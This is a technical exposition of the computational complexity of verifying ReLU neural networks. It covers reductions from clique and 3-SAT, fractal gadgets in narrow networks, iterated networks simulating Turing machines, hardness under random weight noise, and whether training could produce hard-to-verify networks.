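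The network consists of *spikes*, functions that rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0 over a short interval. Three ReLUs make a spike around the number a:

max(0, 8(x − a) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − a)) + max(0, 8(x − a) − 1)

Each vertex has a spike that depends on the input for its color. Each edge has a spike twice as wide that depends on the sum of two inputs. For example, the edge 1–4 has a spike where the red and green inputs add up to 5. The output is the sum of all the spikes.

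| Red, green, blue | Vertex spikes | Sums of pairs | Edge spikes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 13 | 3 | 5, 14, 17 | 3 | 6 |
| 2, 8, 21 | 3 | 10, 23, 29 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.5, 4, 13 | 2 | 5.5, 14.5, 17 | 1 | 3 |

The first input encodes a clique and gives the maximum output of 6. The second does not, because the graph has no edge 2–21. With k colors, the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a suitable clique, and at least 1 lower otherwise.

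The vertex numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 form a *Sidon set*, in which no two pairs have the same sum. If the red vertices were instead numbered 1 and 2 and the green ones 3 and 4, the pairs 1–4 and 2–3 would both add up to 5, and the edge spike could not distinguish them.

Allowing fractional inputs does not create false cliques. A vertex spike is positive only within ⅛ of the vertex's number, so if two vertex spikes are positive, the sum of the inputs is within ¼ of the sum of the two vertices' numbers. An edge spike extends only ¼ from its center, so it can be positive there only if the graph has an edge between those two vertices.

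Subtracting 5 from the output in the example turns the question into whether the output is ever positive. Froese and colleagues then remove all the biases by adding one input. Removing the biases extends the result to robustness queries with tiny boxes, as with the Positive Cut network. It also shows that deciding whether one zonotope fits inside another is W[1]-hard in the number of dimensions.

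Deeper networks are hard for higher classes, called W[2], W[3] and so on, which contain W[1] and presumably harder problems. The problems behind these classes ask whether a formula can be satisfied by setting exactly k variables to true, and each higher class allows one more alternation between "and" and "or". Froese and colleagues prove that verification with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs. (They count the output as a layer, so they write W[ℓ − 1] for ℓ layers.)

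For two or more hidden layers, the k inputs give the numbers of the k true variables. Spikes in the first hidden layer convert them into a value for every variable, and each later layer evaluates one level of the formula, using

- min(1, a₁ + … + aₘ) for "or"
- max(0, a₁ + … + aₘ − m + 1) for "and"

or close variants of these. When h is odd, the formulas contain only negated variables, so naming the same variable twice would make them easier to satisfy. The network then also checks that the k inputs are all different.

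None of this makes verification hard for a particular number of inputs. A query with five inputs and one hidden layer still takes polynomial time, with an exponent of about five. W[1]-hardness means that no algorithm can keep the exponent constant as the number of inputs grows, if the usual assumption is true. (More precise running-time bounds in the same paper assumed ETH.)

### One input and many layers

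With one input and one hidden layer, n ReLUs divide the number line into at most n + 1 intervals, and checking them all is easy. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with one input when the number of layers is unlimited.

Their network unpacks a list from a single number. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and the question is whether setting three of them to true satisfies it. The input 472 then stands for variables 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer compares the input with 100, 200 and so on up to 900, using the approximate step

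max(0, 2(x − t) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − t))

for each threshold t. This is 0 up to t − ½ and 1 from t onwards. Four of the steps are 1, so the first digit is 4. The network subtracts 400 and uses the next layer to find the 7 in the same way. It then passes the three digits to the network for k inputs.

An input such as 399.75 gives a first digit of 3.5, which does not correspond to any variable. The proof needs no gadget to exclude such inputs, because when the formula has no solution, the second network's output is not positive for any list of real numbers.

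Depth can make verification hard even when the inputs do not interact. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up the outputs of several ReLU networks, each with a single input. A verifier can find the largest total by maximizing each network separately. However, for continuous inputs, it is still coNP-complete to decide whether fixing some of the inputs guarantees the predicted label, whatever values the others take. The difficulty comes from maximizing each deep network, since no clauses link the inputs. The problem becomes easy if each input can take only a few listed values, because a program can try every value in every network, or if cubic splines (curves made of cubic pieces) replace the networks.

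### An assignment as one number

The network that unpacks 472 needs about two neurons per layer for each variable. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, from October 2026, reduces the width to four neurons per layer, regardless of the formula's size.

An assignment becomes a number between 0 and 1 in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, true and false gives the digits 1 and 3, which stand for 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The table lists all four encodings, together with the clauses that fail in the formula

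(X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂)

| X₁, X₂ | Digits | Input x | Failed clause | Record p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 1, 1 | 5/16 | none | 0 |
| true, false | 1, 3 | 7/16 | second | 3/4 |
| false, true | 3, 1 | 13/16 | first | 3/16 |
| false, false | 3, 3 | 15/16 | none | 0 |

Ordinary binary digits would not work here. The first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, while the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. With the digits 1 and 3, every encoding lies either between ¼ and ½ or between ¾ and 1. The function that reads the first digit can rise from 1 to 3 in the gap:

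a = 1 + max(0, 8x − 4) − max(0, 8x − 6)

The network then removes this digit by replacing x with max(0, 4x − a). For x = 7/16, it extracts the digit 1, which leaves ¾, and then extracts the digit 3.

The network checks the clauses one at a time and records the failures in a number p. At the start of each clause, it replaces p with ¾ + p/4. The ¾ marks the new clause as failed, and dividing by 4 moves the earlier marks one base-4 digit to the right. The network then reads the n digits of x and subtracts the ¾ when it finds the first true literal. It appends each digit it reads to the end of x, which restores x for the next clause. At the end, p has a digit 3 for every failed clause, and a final group of layers counts these digits.

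The network has to store only x and p, and one more neuron per layer is enough for the intermediate steps. Verification is therefore NP-complete at width 3 if the query allows only the 2ⁿ encodings as inputs. But an ordinary query allows a whole interval, so the network needs a gadget that excludes every input that isn't an encoding, as the Reluplex reduction did.

### The fractal gadget

An ideal version of the gadget removes the first digit if it is 1 or 3 and outputs 1 otherwise:

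- F(x) = 4x − 1 if ¼ ≤ x < ½
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if ¾ ≤ x ≤ 1
- F(x) = 1 everywhere else

The network applies F once per variable. The encoding 7/16 becomes ¾ and then 0. The number 3/8 has the digits 1 and 2, so it becomes ½ and then 1. Since F(1) = 1, a rejected number stays at 1. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly at the 2ⁿ encodings. Each application doubles the number of zeros, and the gadget is named after the self-similar pattern they form. Because the network reuses the same small block, its width need not grow with the number of variables.

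F jumps from 1 to 0 at ¼ and at ¾, so no ReLU network can compute it exactly. The actual gadget falls from 1 to 0 over a short distance ε just before each of these points, and needs only two neurons per layer. During each fall it takes the values ¾ and ¼, which the next application maps to 0. For two variables, this adds four false zeros, at ¼ − ¼ε, ¼ − ¾ε, ¾ − ¼ε and ¾ − ¾ε.

The false zeros soon outnumber the correct ones as variables are added. The gadget takes every value strictly between 0 and 1 at four points, so n applications produce 2 · 4ⁿ⁻¹ zeros. With ten variables, only 1,024 of the 524,288 zeros are encodings.

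However, each false zero lies within ε of a shorter encoding, such as ¼, which has the single digit 1. The network therefore passes x through a filter before checking the clauses. The filter keeps the first n digits if they are all 1 or 3 and fills any missing digits with 1. It turns ¼ into 5/16, the encoding for "true, true", and ¾ into 13/16. Points very close to ¼ or ¾ end up at or very close to these encodings.

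The network's output is the number of failed clauses plus the gadget's output. If the formula is satisfiable, the network outputs 0 at every encoding of a satisfying assignment. If it is unsatisfiable, the output is at least ½ for every x from 0 to 1. This is because the gadget adds 1 at inputs it rejects, and at inputs at or near one of its zeros, the clause checks add at least 1, apart from a small error. A fourth neuron per layer carries the gadget's output past the clause checks, so the width is 4.

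Multiplying the gadget's result by the number of clauses m gives a much wider gap. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment violates almost one eighth of the clauses. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish a network whose minimum is 0 from one whose minimum is nearly m/8.

### Where narrow networks become hard

| Neurons per layer | Only encodings permitted | All inputs from 0 to 1 permitted |
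|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

In a network with one input and one neuron per layer, each layer's output either never falls or never rises as its input grows, so the same is true of the whole network. With L layers, the output has at most 2L + 2 straight pieces, and the inputs that give 0 form a single interval. Two neurons per layer are enough to produce an output that both falls and rises. The fractal gadget's output falls and rises twice, and each repetition of the gadget multiplies the number of falling and rising pieces by four.

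*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* conjectures that verification is already NP-hard at width 2. Its proof does not work at width 3 because no neuron is free to carry the gadget's result past the clause checks. Using that result as the starting value of p would remove the need for an extra neuron, but the proof would then fail for some inputs on the gadget's steep parts.

### Running a narrow network repeatedly

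A month later, in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues studied what happens when a network's output becomes its next input. Questions of this kind arise with controllers that act at every time step. The paper's networks have four inputs, four outputs and four neurons per layer, and the problem is to decide whether some permitted starting point reaches a bad region within T steps. The complexity of this problem depends on how T is written in the input.

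| Time limit T | Complexity |
|---|---|
| written as T separate marks | NP-complete |
| written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

In the first case, the query's length grows in proportion to T, and joining T copies of the network produces an ordinary deep network of manageable size. When T is written in binary, 21 digits can specify more than a million steps, so the joined network can be exponentially larger than the query. *NEXP* is defined like NP but allows exponential time to check a certificate. NEXP-complete problems provably lie outside P, so this result does not depend on assuming P ≠ NP. When queries set no limit on the number of steps, no program can answer all of them correctly, however long it runs.

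In the proof, the network simulates a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, again with the digits 1 and 3. A second stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and a third stores intermediate results. When the machine moves along the tape, the network removes a digit from one of the first two numbers and adds it to the other.

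The fourth number, v, flags invalid digits. Before the network reads each digit, a gadget computes an error that is 0 if the digit is 1 or 3 and positive if it is 0 or 2, apart from boundary points. The network replaces v with the larger of v and this error, so once v is positive it stays positive. Because this method tests one digit at a time, the same network works for an input of any length, whereas the fractal gadget has to test all n digits at the start and its ε depends on the formula.

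One such network can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program on its tape. The problem is therefore undecidable when the network can be applied any number of times, even if the network is fixed and only the starting point varies.

The bad region in this construction requires v to be exactly 0. A first digit just outside the permitted range, such as x = 0.50025, raises the flag by only 0.001. Bournez and colleagues also state that questions with a tolerance are NP-complete for networks of width 6 with smooth activation functions such as tanh.

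### How contrived the networks are

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* presents narrow networks as a reasonable abstraction of very deep architectures that repeat blocks of a fixed width. The networks it constructs may have a similar shape, but they are very sensitive to their input. Removing a digit multiplies any error in x by 4. With n variables, each clause removes n digits, so m clauses can multiply the error by 4ᵐⁿ. This factor is 256 for two variables and two clauses, and about 10⁶⁰²⁰ for 50 variables and 200 clauses.

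The false zeros are the reason this matters. Near a false zero, the filtered input can differ slightly from an encoding, and this difference must remain small after all the clause checks and the final count. The proof therefore chooses

ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)

and the gadget needs a slope of 1/ε.

| Variables | Clauses | Slope of the gadget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 10¹² |
| 3 | 8 | about 10⁷⁷ |
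| 50 | 200 | about 10³⁶³⁰⁵ |

A standard 64-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about 10³⁰⁸. The theorem allows these weights because the number of binary digits needed to write them is polynomial in the size of the formula. The largest slope in the table takes about 120,000 binary digits.

The input also needs high precision, at two binary digits per variable. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so it can encode at most 26 variables, and a computer can try all 67 million assignments. If a network with one input between 0 and 1 uses 32-bit arithmetic, a verifier can run it on all of the about 1.07 billion possible inputs in 18 minutes, at a million runs per second. Hardness with a single input therefore depends on arithmetic without a fixed limit on precision.

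Repeated networks have the same problem. Bournez and colleagues point out that each movement of the tape multiplies an error by 4, so an error of δ grows to about 4ᵏδ after k movements. They believe that the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases disappear if the network cannot increase the distance between two inputs, a property that some training methods ensure.

The clique networks are much less extreme. They have one hidden layer, and the numbers in their Sidon sets grow no faster than about the cube of the number of vertices. For 1,000 vertices, the numbers need not exceed about a billion, which a 64-bit number can store exactly. But each vertex spike is only ¼ wide, on a scale that may run to a billion, so the output is 0 for almost all inputs. Rescaling the inputs to lie between 0 and 1 could raise some weights to about 10¹⁰. Reductions can avoid such large weights when the number of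 inputs can grow, and a construction from July 2026 combines small weights with tolerance to noise.

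## July 2026: random changes to the weights do not remove the hardness

The fractal gadget works only if some of its weights are correct to thousands of digits. This suggests a general objection to the hardness proofs. Hard networks may exist only where many weights match exactly, which is common in networks built by a reduction but almost never happens after training. If so, a slight random change to every weight would make a hard network easy to verify, and the theorems would cover only isolated choices of weights.

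In July 2026, Soltanalian proved that some constructed networks are still hard to verify after random noise changes every weight and bias, even when the size of the noise does not shrink as the networks grow.

### What noise does to the Reluplex network

The objection holds for some constructions. The repaired Reluplex query requires y to equal m, its largest possible value, and a satisfying assignment reaches m exactly. If noise lowers that maximum by even a billionth, no input gives a bad output, and the query becomes safe for every formula.

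The version with one hidden layer is less fragile. Its largest output is n/2 for a satisfiable formula and at most n/2 − 1 for an unsatisfiable one, if every clause has three different variables. (The earlier margin of ⅓ also covered clauses that repeat a variable.) With a limit halfway between the two values, tiny errors do not change the answer. But an unsatisfiable formula can have an assignment that makes only one clause false, so the gap can stay at 1 as the formula gets longer and the number of noisy weights grows.

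The errors do not cancel out, because verification concerns the largest output. For example, a formula can contain the eight contradictory clauses on three variables, plus a clause (A or B or Xᵢ) for each of many further variables Xᵢ. If A and B are true, each Xᵢ can be 0 or 1 without making any clause false. In the exact network, both settings contribute ½ to the output. Noise makes one setting contribute slightly more than the other, and the maximum includes the larger contribution for every i.

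If the noise on each weight and bias has standard deviation σ, this effect raises the maximum by about 0.75σ per variable on average. With σ = 0.0005 and about 1,400 variables, the total increase exceeds ½, so the query becomes unsafe even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Smoothed analysis

*Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) introduced a way to study what noise does to hard problems. Spielman and Teng wanted to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice, even though it takes exponentially many steps on some contrived inputs. Earlier work had shown that the method is fast on average for random inputs, but real inputs may look nothing like random ones.

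Smoothed analysis combines the two approaches. An adversary first chooses the worst possible input x, and random noise then changes every number in it. The measure is the average running time over the noise, for the worst choice of x:

max over x of E[T(x + σg)]

Here T is the running time, g is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. Spielman and Teng also scale the noise to the size of the numbers in x. An algorithm has *polynomial smoothed complexity* if this quantity is at most polynomial in the input size and 1/σ. Spielman and Teng explain the name in a later paper with the same main title. If you plot running time over all inputs and blur the plot slightly, the smoothed complexity is the height of the highest remaining peak.

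They proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. Reluplex extends the simplex method, so one might hope for a similar result for verifiers.

*Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (Röglin, 2020) explains that random noise makes some NP-hard problems easier to solve, but not others. One that becomes easier is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most profitable set of items within a weight limit. One algorithm for it keeps a list of selections that no other selection beats on both weight and profit. If there are n items and each has twice the weight and profit of the one before, all 2ⁿ selections stay on the list. Random noise in the weights reduces the list's expected length to a polynomial in n.

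By contrast, the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, stays hard when small random noise is added to the distances. It is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2. Small enough noise cannot make a longer tour look shorter than the best one, so a fast algorithm for noisy distances would also solve the exact problem.

The constructed networks with weights such as 1 and −1 resemble the traveling salesman problem. Their gap of one clause remains if the noise size σ shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The definition permits this, because a running time polynomial in 1/σ is then still polynomial in m. The older reductions therefore suggest that verification is hard under shrinking noise. Noise of a fixed size disturbs a large network much more, so only a growing gap would remain.

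Noise sometimes helps with the related problem of learning a network from input-output examples. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) discusses a 2021 algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that learns one-hidden-layer networks in polynomial time if the inputs are Gaussian and the weights are noisy. The noise keeps an adversary from choosing highly degenerate weights. Under an assumption from cryptography, Daniely and colleagues prove that the same noise is not enough for networks with one more layer.

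### Formulas that fail in many clauses

The gap grows with the network only if every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula leaves many clauses false. Ordinary 3-SAT does not guarantee this, since a formula with a million clauses may be unsatisfiable because eight of them cannot all be true at once.

*Some optimal inapproximability results* (Håstad, 2002) gives the full proof of the theorem that also provided the wide gap for narrow networks. The theorem concerns formulas with exactly three literals in every clause. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish the satisfiable ones from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses.

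The fraction is at least 7/8. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of their eight possible settings, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and some assignment satisfies at least that fraction.

The theorem builds on the *PCP theorem*, which concerns certificates for problems in NP. An ordinary certificate may contain a single wrong step anywhere, so a program may have to read all of it to find the error. The PCP theorem provides a longer format in which a program that reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits has a good chance of detecting that no valid certificate exists. Clauses can express these checks. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, every attempted certificate fails at least a fixed share of the checks, so every assignment leaves at least a fixed share of the clauses false.

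Soltanalian sets ε = 1/40, which makes the limit 9/10. The reduction then starts from formulas where either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment leaves at least m/10 of them false. Making 64 copies of the formula, each with its own variables, ensures that m is at least 64 and leaves these fractions unchanged.

### Four ReLUs per clause

The network has one hidden layer, with four ReLUs for each clause. If the clause's literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, these ReLUs contribute

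z = ⅔ · [max(0, q₁ − ½) + max(0, q₂ − ½) + max(0, q₃ − ½)] − max(0, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − ⅓)

to the output. The first three ReLUs reward true literals, and the fourth removes the surplus when there is more than one.

| True literals | Reward | Surplus removed | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

When every input is 0 or 1, each true clause therefore contributes exactly ⅓ and each false clause contributes nothing.

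Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot do better. If every input is ½, the first three ReLUs output 0 and the fourth outputs 1/6, so z = −1/6. For the general case, round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going up. Soltanalian proves that rounding never lowers the total over all clauses. In fact, it never lowers z for any single clause:

- Suppose the clause is false after rounding. Each of its literals was then at most ½ before, so the first three ReLUs output 0 and z was at most 0. After rounding, z is exactly 0.
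- Suppose instead that t of its literals are true after rounding, where t is at least 1, and that their values before rounding added up to S. The reward was ⅔(S − t/2), and the fourth ReLU removed at least (S − 1)/3. So z was at most ⅓(S − t + 1). Since S cannot exceed t, this is at most ⅓, the value after rounding.

The network's largest output is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

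Two small blocks in Soltanalian's experiments show this. Each has three variables, eight clauses and 32 ReLUs. The first contains all eight possible clauses on its variables, so every assignment makes exactly one clause false and the largest output is 7/3. The second leaves out (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and repeats one of the other clauses, so setting all three variables to false satisfies every clause and the largest output is 8/3.

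| Value of all three inputs | Unsatisfiable block | Satisfiable block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/3 | 8/3 |
| ¼ | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| ½ | −4/3 | −4/3 |

In the faulty 2017 reduction, setting every input to ½ made all eight clauses look true. Here, the same setting gives an output far below the maximum, so no separate gadget is needed to exclude it.

### Why the answer survives the noise

For a satisfiable formula, the largest output is m/3, or 20m/60. If every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, the output is at most 18m/60. The query is whether the output always stays at or below 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. Both the margin and the number of weights grow in proportion to m, so the relevant quantity is how far the noise can move the output per clause.

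Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with σ = 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, including biases that were 0, then rounds the results to a fixed number of binary digits and limits them to the range from −2 to 2. The permitted inputs and the output limit do not change.

Suppose the noise changes one hidden weight or bias by δ. All inputs lie between 0 and 1, so that ReLU's total and its output each change by at most δ. Its output weight is at most 2 in absolute value, so the network's output changes by at most 2δ. In the exact network, the first three ReLUs of a clause reach at most ½ and the fourth reaches at most ⅔, so changing an output weight by δ changes the network's output by at most ½δ for the first three and ⅔δ for the fourth.

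Each of the first three ReLUs has an input weight, a bias and an output weight. The fourth has up to three input weights, a bias and an output weight. Adding up the effects for one clause gives

3 · (2 + 2 + ½) + (4 · 2 + ⅔) = 22⅙

With a small allowance for the rest of the network, the total for the whole network is at most 23m. The average absolute size of the Gaussian noise is about 0.8σ, so on average the output moves by at most

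0.8 · 23m / 2048 ≈ 0.009m

The margin is m/60, or about 0.017m, which is nearly twice as large. This comparison holds for all inputs at once, including any input that combines the most favorable errors.

The actual movement could exceed the average, but a sum of hundreds of independent terms rarely strays far from its mean. A standard inequality for Gaussian noise shows that the query keeps its answer with probability at least

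1 − e^(−m/8)

The chance of a changed answer is at most 0.034% for 64 clauses and below 10⁻⁴³ for 800 clauses. Soltanalian points out that the cut-based networks would allow a similar proof, because the size of the largest cut is also hard to approximate.

### The theorem about verifiers

Noise makes the reduction random, so the theorem uses a class of problems that randomized programs can solve. A problem is in *BPP* if some randomized program answers every instance in polynomial time, each correctly with probability at least ⅔. Running the program repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes an error as unlikely as desired. Most theorists believe that BPP equals P and does not contain all of NP.

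Soltanalian's theorem states that no complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, unless NP is contained in BPP. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each ReLU has at most three inputs and all weights and biases lie between −1 and 1 before noise is added.

To prove it, suppose such a verifier exists. A program could then decide which of Håstad's two kinds a formula belongs to:

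1. Build the network for the formula.
2. Add random noise to its weights and biases.
3. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier reports "unsafe", and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

Three things can go wrong. The noise may change the correct answer to the query, with probability at most e⁻⁸. The verifier may run out of time, with probability at most 1/100, since a running time can exceed 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. And a computer can only approximate Gaussian noise with coin flips, which adds at most 1/100. The total probability of error is at most about 2%, well below the ⅓ that BPP allows. Since distinguishing the two kinds of formula is NP-hard, every problem in NP would be in BPP.

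Unless NP is contained in BPP, the same method also rules out a verifier that is fast on most noisy copies of every network. The theorem about averages does not rule this out, because a few extremely slow cases can make an average large. Suppose a verifier were fast on just 1% of the noisy copies of each network. A program could keep drawing new noise until one run finished quickly, which would take about 100 attempts on average. The answer would still be reliable, because the noise almost never changes it for long formulas. Under the same assumption, therefore, for every complete verifier and every polynomial time limit, there is some starting network for which more than 99% of the noisy copies take longer than the limit.

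### Experiments with growing and fixed gaps

Soltanalian ran several experiments to check the construction and illustrate the role of the gap. On 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses, a mixed-integer solver found a maximum that matched (m − u)/3 to within 10⁻¹⁴.

Another experiment added noise to the two eight-clause blocks and computed the exact maximum of each noisy block. Each block has only three inputs, so the maximum can be found by checking the points where switching boundaries and faces of the input box meet. The experiment also combined blocks with separate inputs into larger networks, up to 128 blocks with 4,096 ReLUs in total. At σ = 0.042, the answer was unchanged in 69.5% of cases for a single block and in 99.1% for 128 blocks. This σ is 86 times as large as the one in the theorem, so the proof's limit is quite conservative for these networks.

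More blocks help at some noise levels, but not at σ = 0.063. There the noise shifts the maximum systematically to one side, so the shifts add up across blocks instead of averaging out.

Soltanalian compared two families built from the same blocks to isolate the effect of the gap. In the first, every block contributes to the gap, so the margin grows with the number of blocks. In the second, only one block contributes, so the margin stays at 1/6, half the contribution of a single clause. The table shows the noise level at which the sensitivity bound still guarantees the right answer in half of the trials.

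| Blocks | Growing gap | Fixed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00115 | 0.00115 |
| 128 | 0.00113 | 0.0000085 |

As blocks are added, the tolerable noise hardly changes if the gap grows with them, but falls roughly in proportion to the number of blocks if the gap is fixed. That decline is the weakness of the Reluplex network. These experiments measure only whether the answer stays the same under noise. The combined networks are easy to verify, because a program can maximize each block separately.

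### How much of weight space is hard

The sensitivity bound also applies to non-random changes. If no weight or bias changes by more than 1/1,400, the output moves by at most 23m/1,400, which is less than m/60. Each constructed network therefore lies inside a box in weight space where the query has the same answer for every network. The hard cases thus fill regions of weight space and do not depend on exact matches between weights.

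The noise also leaves the formula recoverable by rounding the weights. The formula determines which inputs each ReLU receives and whether their weights are positive or negative. The nonzero weights that encode it are at least ⅓ in absolute value, so noise of 0.0005 practically never changes a sign. Röglin notes that under this kind of noise in general, the adversary still controls the combinatorial structure of the problem, which in a constructed network is the wiring.

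These regions are also tiny compared with the whole space. For 64 clauses, the network has up to 900 weights and biases, and the box around it takes up about 10⁻³¹⁰⁰ of the space in which each can vary between −2 and 2. There are many such boxes because there are many formulas, but choosing weights at random is still not a practical way to find one. Spielman and Teng make the same point about smoothed analysis in general, where small noise reaches only an exponentially small part of what an average over all random inputs would cover. None of this settles whether training leads into such regions.

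The noise also leaves missing connections at 0, so the noisy networks are not fully connected. If each of the 4m ReLUs received a noisy weight from each of the n inputs, the sensitivity bound would grow to about 8mn, and the proof would work only for noise smaller than about 1/(400n). Verification would remain hard in the smoothed sense, since 1/σ is still polynomial, but the tolerance would no longer be constant and would shrink as the number of inputs grows.

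The original objection still largely applies to narrow networks. Bournez and colleagues state that their simulation of a Turing machine is not a robustness result, because it requires exactly encoded inputs. An error of 2⁻¹¹ in one of the stored numbers would grow to more than 1 after six movements of the tape. Soltanalian's theorem shows that some hard networks tolerate noise, but not that every construction does.

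In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studies weight errors chosen by an adversary rather than at random. The question is whether some combination of weights within given ranges, together with a permitted input, can produce a bad output. This models faults in computer memory or imprecise analog chips. The question is complete for ∃ℝ even without ReLUs. ∃ℝ is the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger.

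In ordinary verification the weights are known, so each neuron's total is linear in its inputs. When the weights are unknown too, the difficulty comes from multiplying unknowns by each other, which lets the network express conditions such as ab = 1. Wurm shows that narrowing the ranges as the network grows does not help, at least when two connections can share the same weight. Soltanalian's noise, by contrast, is drawn once before verification starts, so the weights are known and the problem stays in the same complexity class.

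Soltanalian's theorem still considers the worst case over starting networks, so it does not predict how long a verifier needs for networks trained on a particular kind of data. It also does not rule out fast verification of networks that have gained wide margins through training.

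## Whether training could produce a hard network

To ask precisely whether training can lead to a hard network, we can give the verifier a *training recipe* instead of a list of weights. The recipe consists of the architecture, the training data, the starting weights, the random seed and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. For a recipe R, write train(R) for the network that training returns. Verification is then hard for trained networks if

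∀V ∀k ∃(R, X, Q): V answers (train(R), X, Q) wrongly, or takes more than sᵏ steps

where s is the combined length of the recipe, the trained network and the rest of the query.

This problem is no harder than ordinary verification as long as training takes polynomial time, because a verifier can run the recipe and then check the resulting network. Real training meets this condition, since computers round every weight to a fixed number of digits. In exact arithmetic, the number of digits could roughly triple at each step even with one hidden layer, because the gradient multiplies up to three weights. *Why ReLU?* (2026) shows that if the activation function is a polynomial, there is probably no fast randomized algorithm for deciding whether one coordinate of the gradient is positive or negative, even for a single step.

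Whether the problem is hard depends on who chooses the recipe.

| Starting weights | Training data | Verifying the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| an adversary picks them | the starting network already fits them | NP-hard |
| fixed, with a special design | an adversary picks them | NP-hard, for an activation function other than the ReLU |
| random | an adversary picks them | no known theorem |
| random | ordinary | no known theorem |

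### An adversary who picks the starting weights

An adversary who controls the starting weights can start with a constructed network. For example, the adversary could run the 3-SAT network with 300 ReLUs on a thousand arbitrary inputs and use its outputs as the labels. The error is then 0 before training begins, so the gradient is 0 and no step changes the weights. The trained network is therefore as hard to verify as the constructed one.

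An engineer would notice an error of 0 at the first step, but the adversary does not need a perfect fit. Many people fine-tune a network that someone else trained, adjusting it to their own data. The answer to the query about Soltanalian's network stays the same if no weight or bias changes by more than 1/1,400, so a short round of fine-tuning on unrelated data could preserve it, as long as the fine-tuning adds no new connections.

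### An adversary who picks only the data

It is less obvious that data alone could produce a hard network from starting weights fixed in advance. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) provides the best evidence. It studies *stochastic gradient descent* that adjusts the weights after each example. The paper shows that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, one can design a network and starting weights from which stochastic gradient descent learns the class about equally well. The starting weights do not depend on which function in the class the network must learn.

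Their network works like a small computer, and the training steps write to its memory. It has three main ingredients:

- The activation function cubes totals between −1 and 1, but is constant at 2 for totals above 3/2 and at −2 for totals below −3/2. On the constant parts the gradient is 0, so training cannot change the weights that lead into the neuron.
- Logic gates use only the constant parts. An "and" gate adds two values, each 2 or −2, and subtracts 2. The total is 2, −2 or −6, so the gate works correctly and training leaves it alone.
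- The sign of a weight stores one bit of memory. If the gates open a path from this weight to the output and the network then answers wrongly, the training step multiplies the weight by exactly −1. If the gates close the path, the weight stays as it is.

Abbe and Sandon's construction can produce hard networks, although they do not discuss verification. Each training example can encode one clause of a 3-SAT formula and have the label "true", with the network designed to output "false" while it collects clauses. Every output is then wrong, so every training step can write to memory. After the last example, the memory holds the whole formula, and the gates switch to a second program that checks whether an input satisfies the formula.

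A verification query can permit every input made of 1s and −1s and be unsafe if the trained network outputs "true" on any of them. This query is unsafe exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The starting weights depend only on the numbers of variables and clauses, and the training data encode the formula. So unless P = NP, no theorem can show that all networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are easy to verify. A theorem of this kind would have to restrict the training recipe, for example by requiring ReLUs, random starting weights or a small learning rate.

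### How contrived the special start is

The starting network is far stranger than the ones in the 3-SAT reductions. It needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, however few bits it has to store. Signals pass through several cubing neurons on their way to the output and become tiny, so it takes that many units to produce an output of 1 or −1. Abbe and Sandon note that an activation function with the exponent 11/9 instead of 3 would reduce the minimum to about 1,000.

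The starting weights also involve 364th roots, which a computer has to round. A second version of the construction tolerates small errors at every step. Its learning rate is about 2 × 10⁸³, and its proof applies only to networks with more than 10²³ inputs. These numbers do not change with the size of the problem, so they do not affect a theorem about polynomial time.

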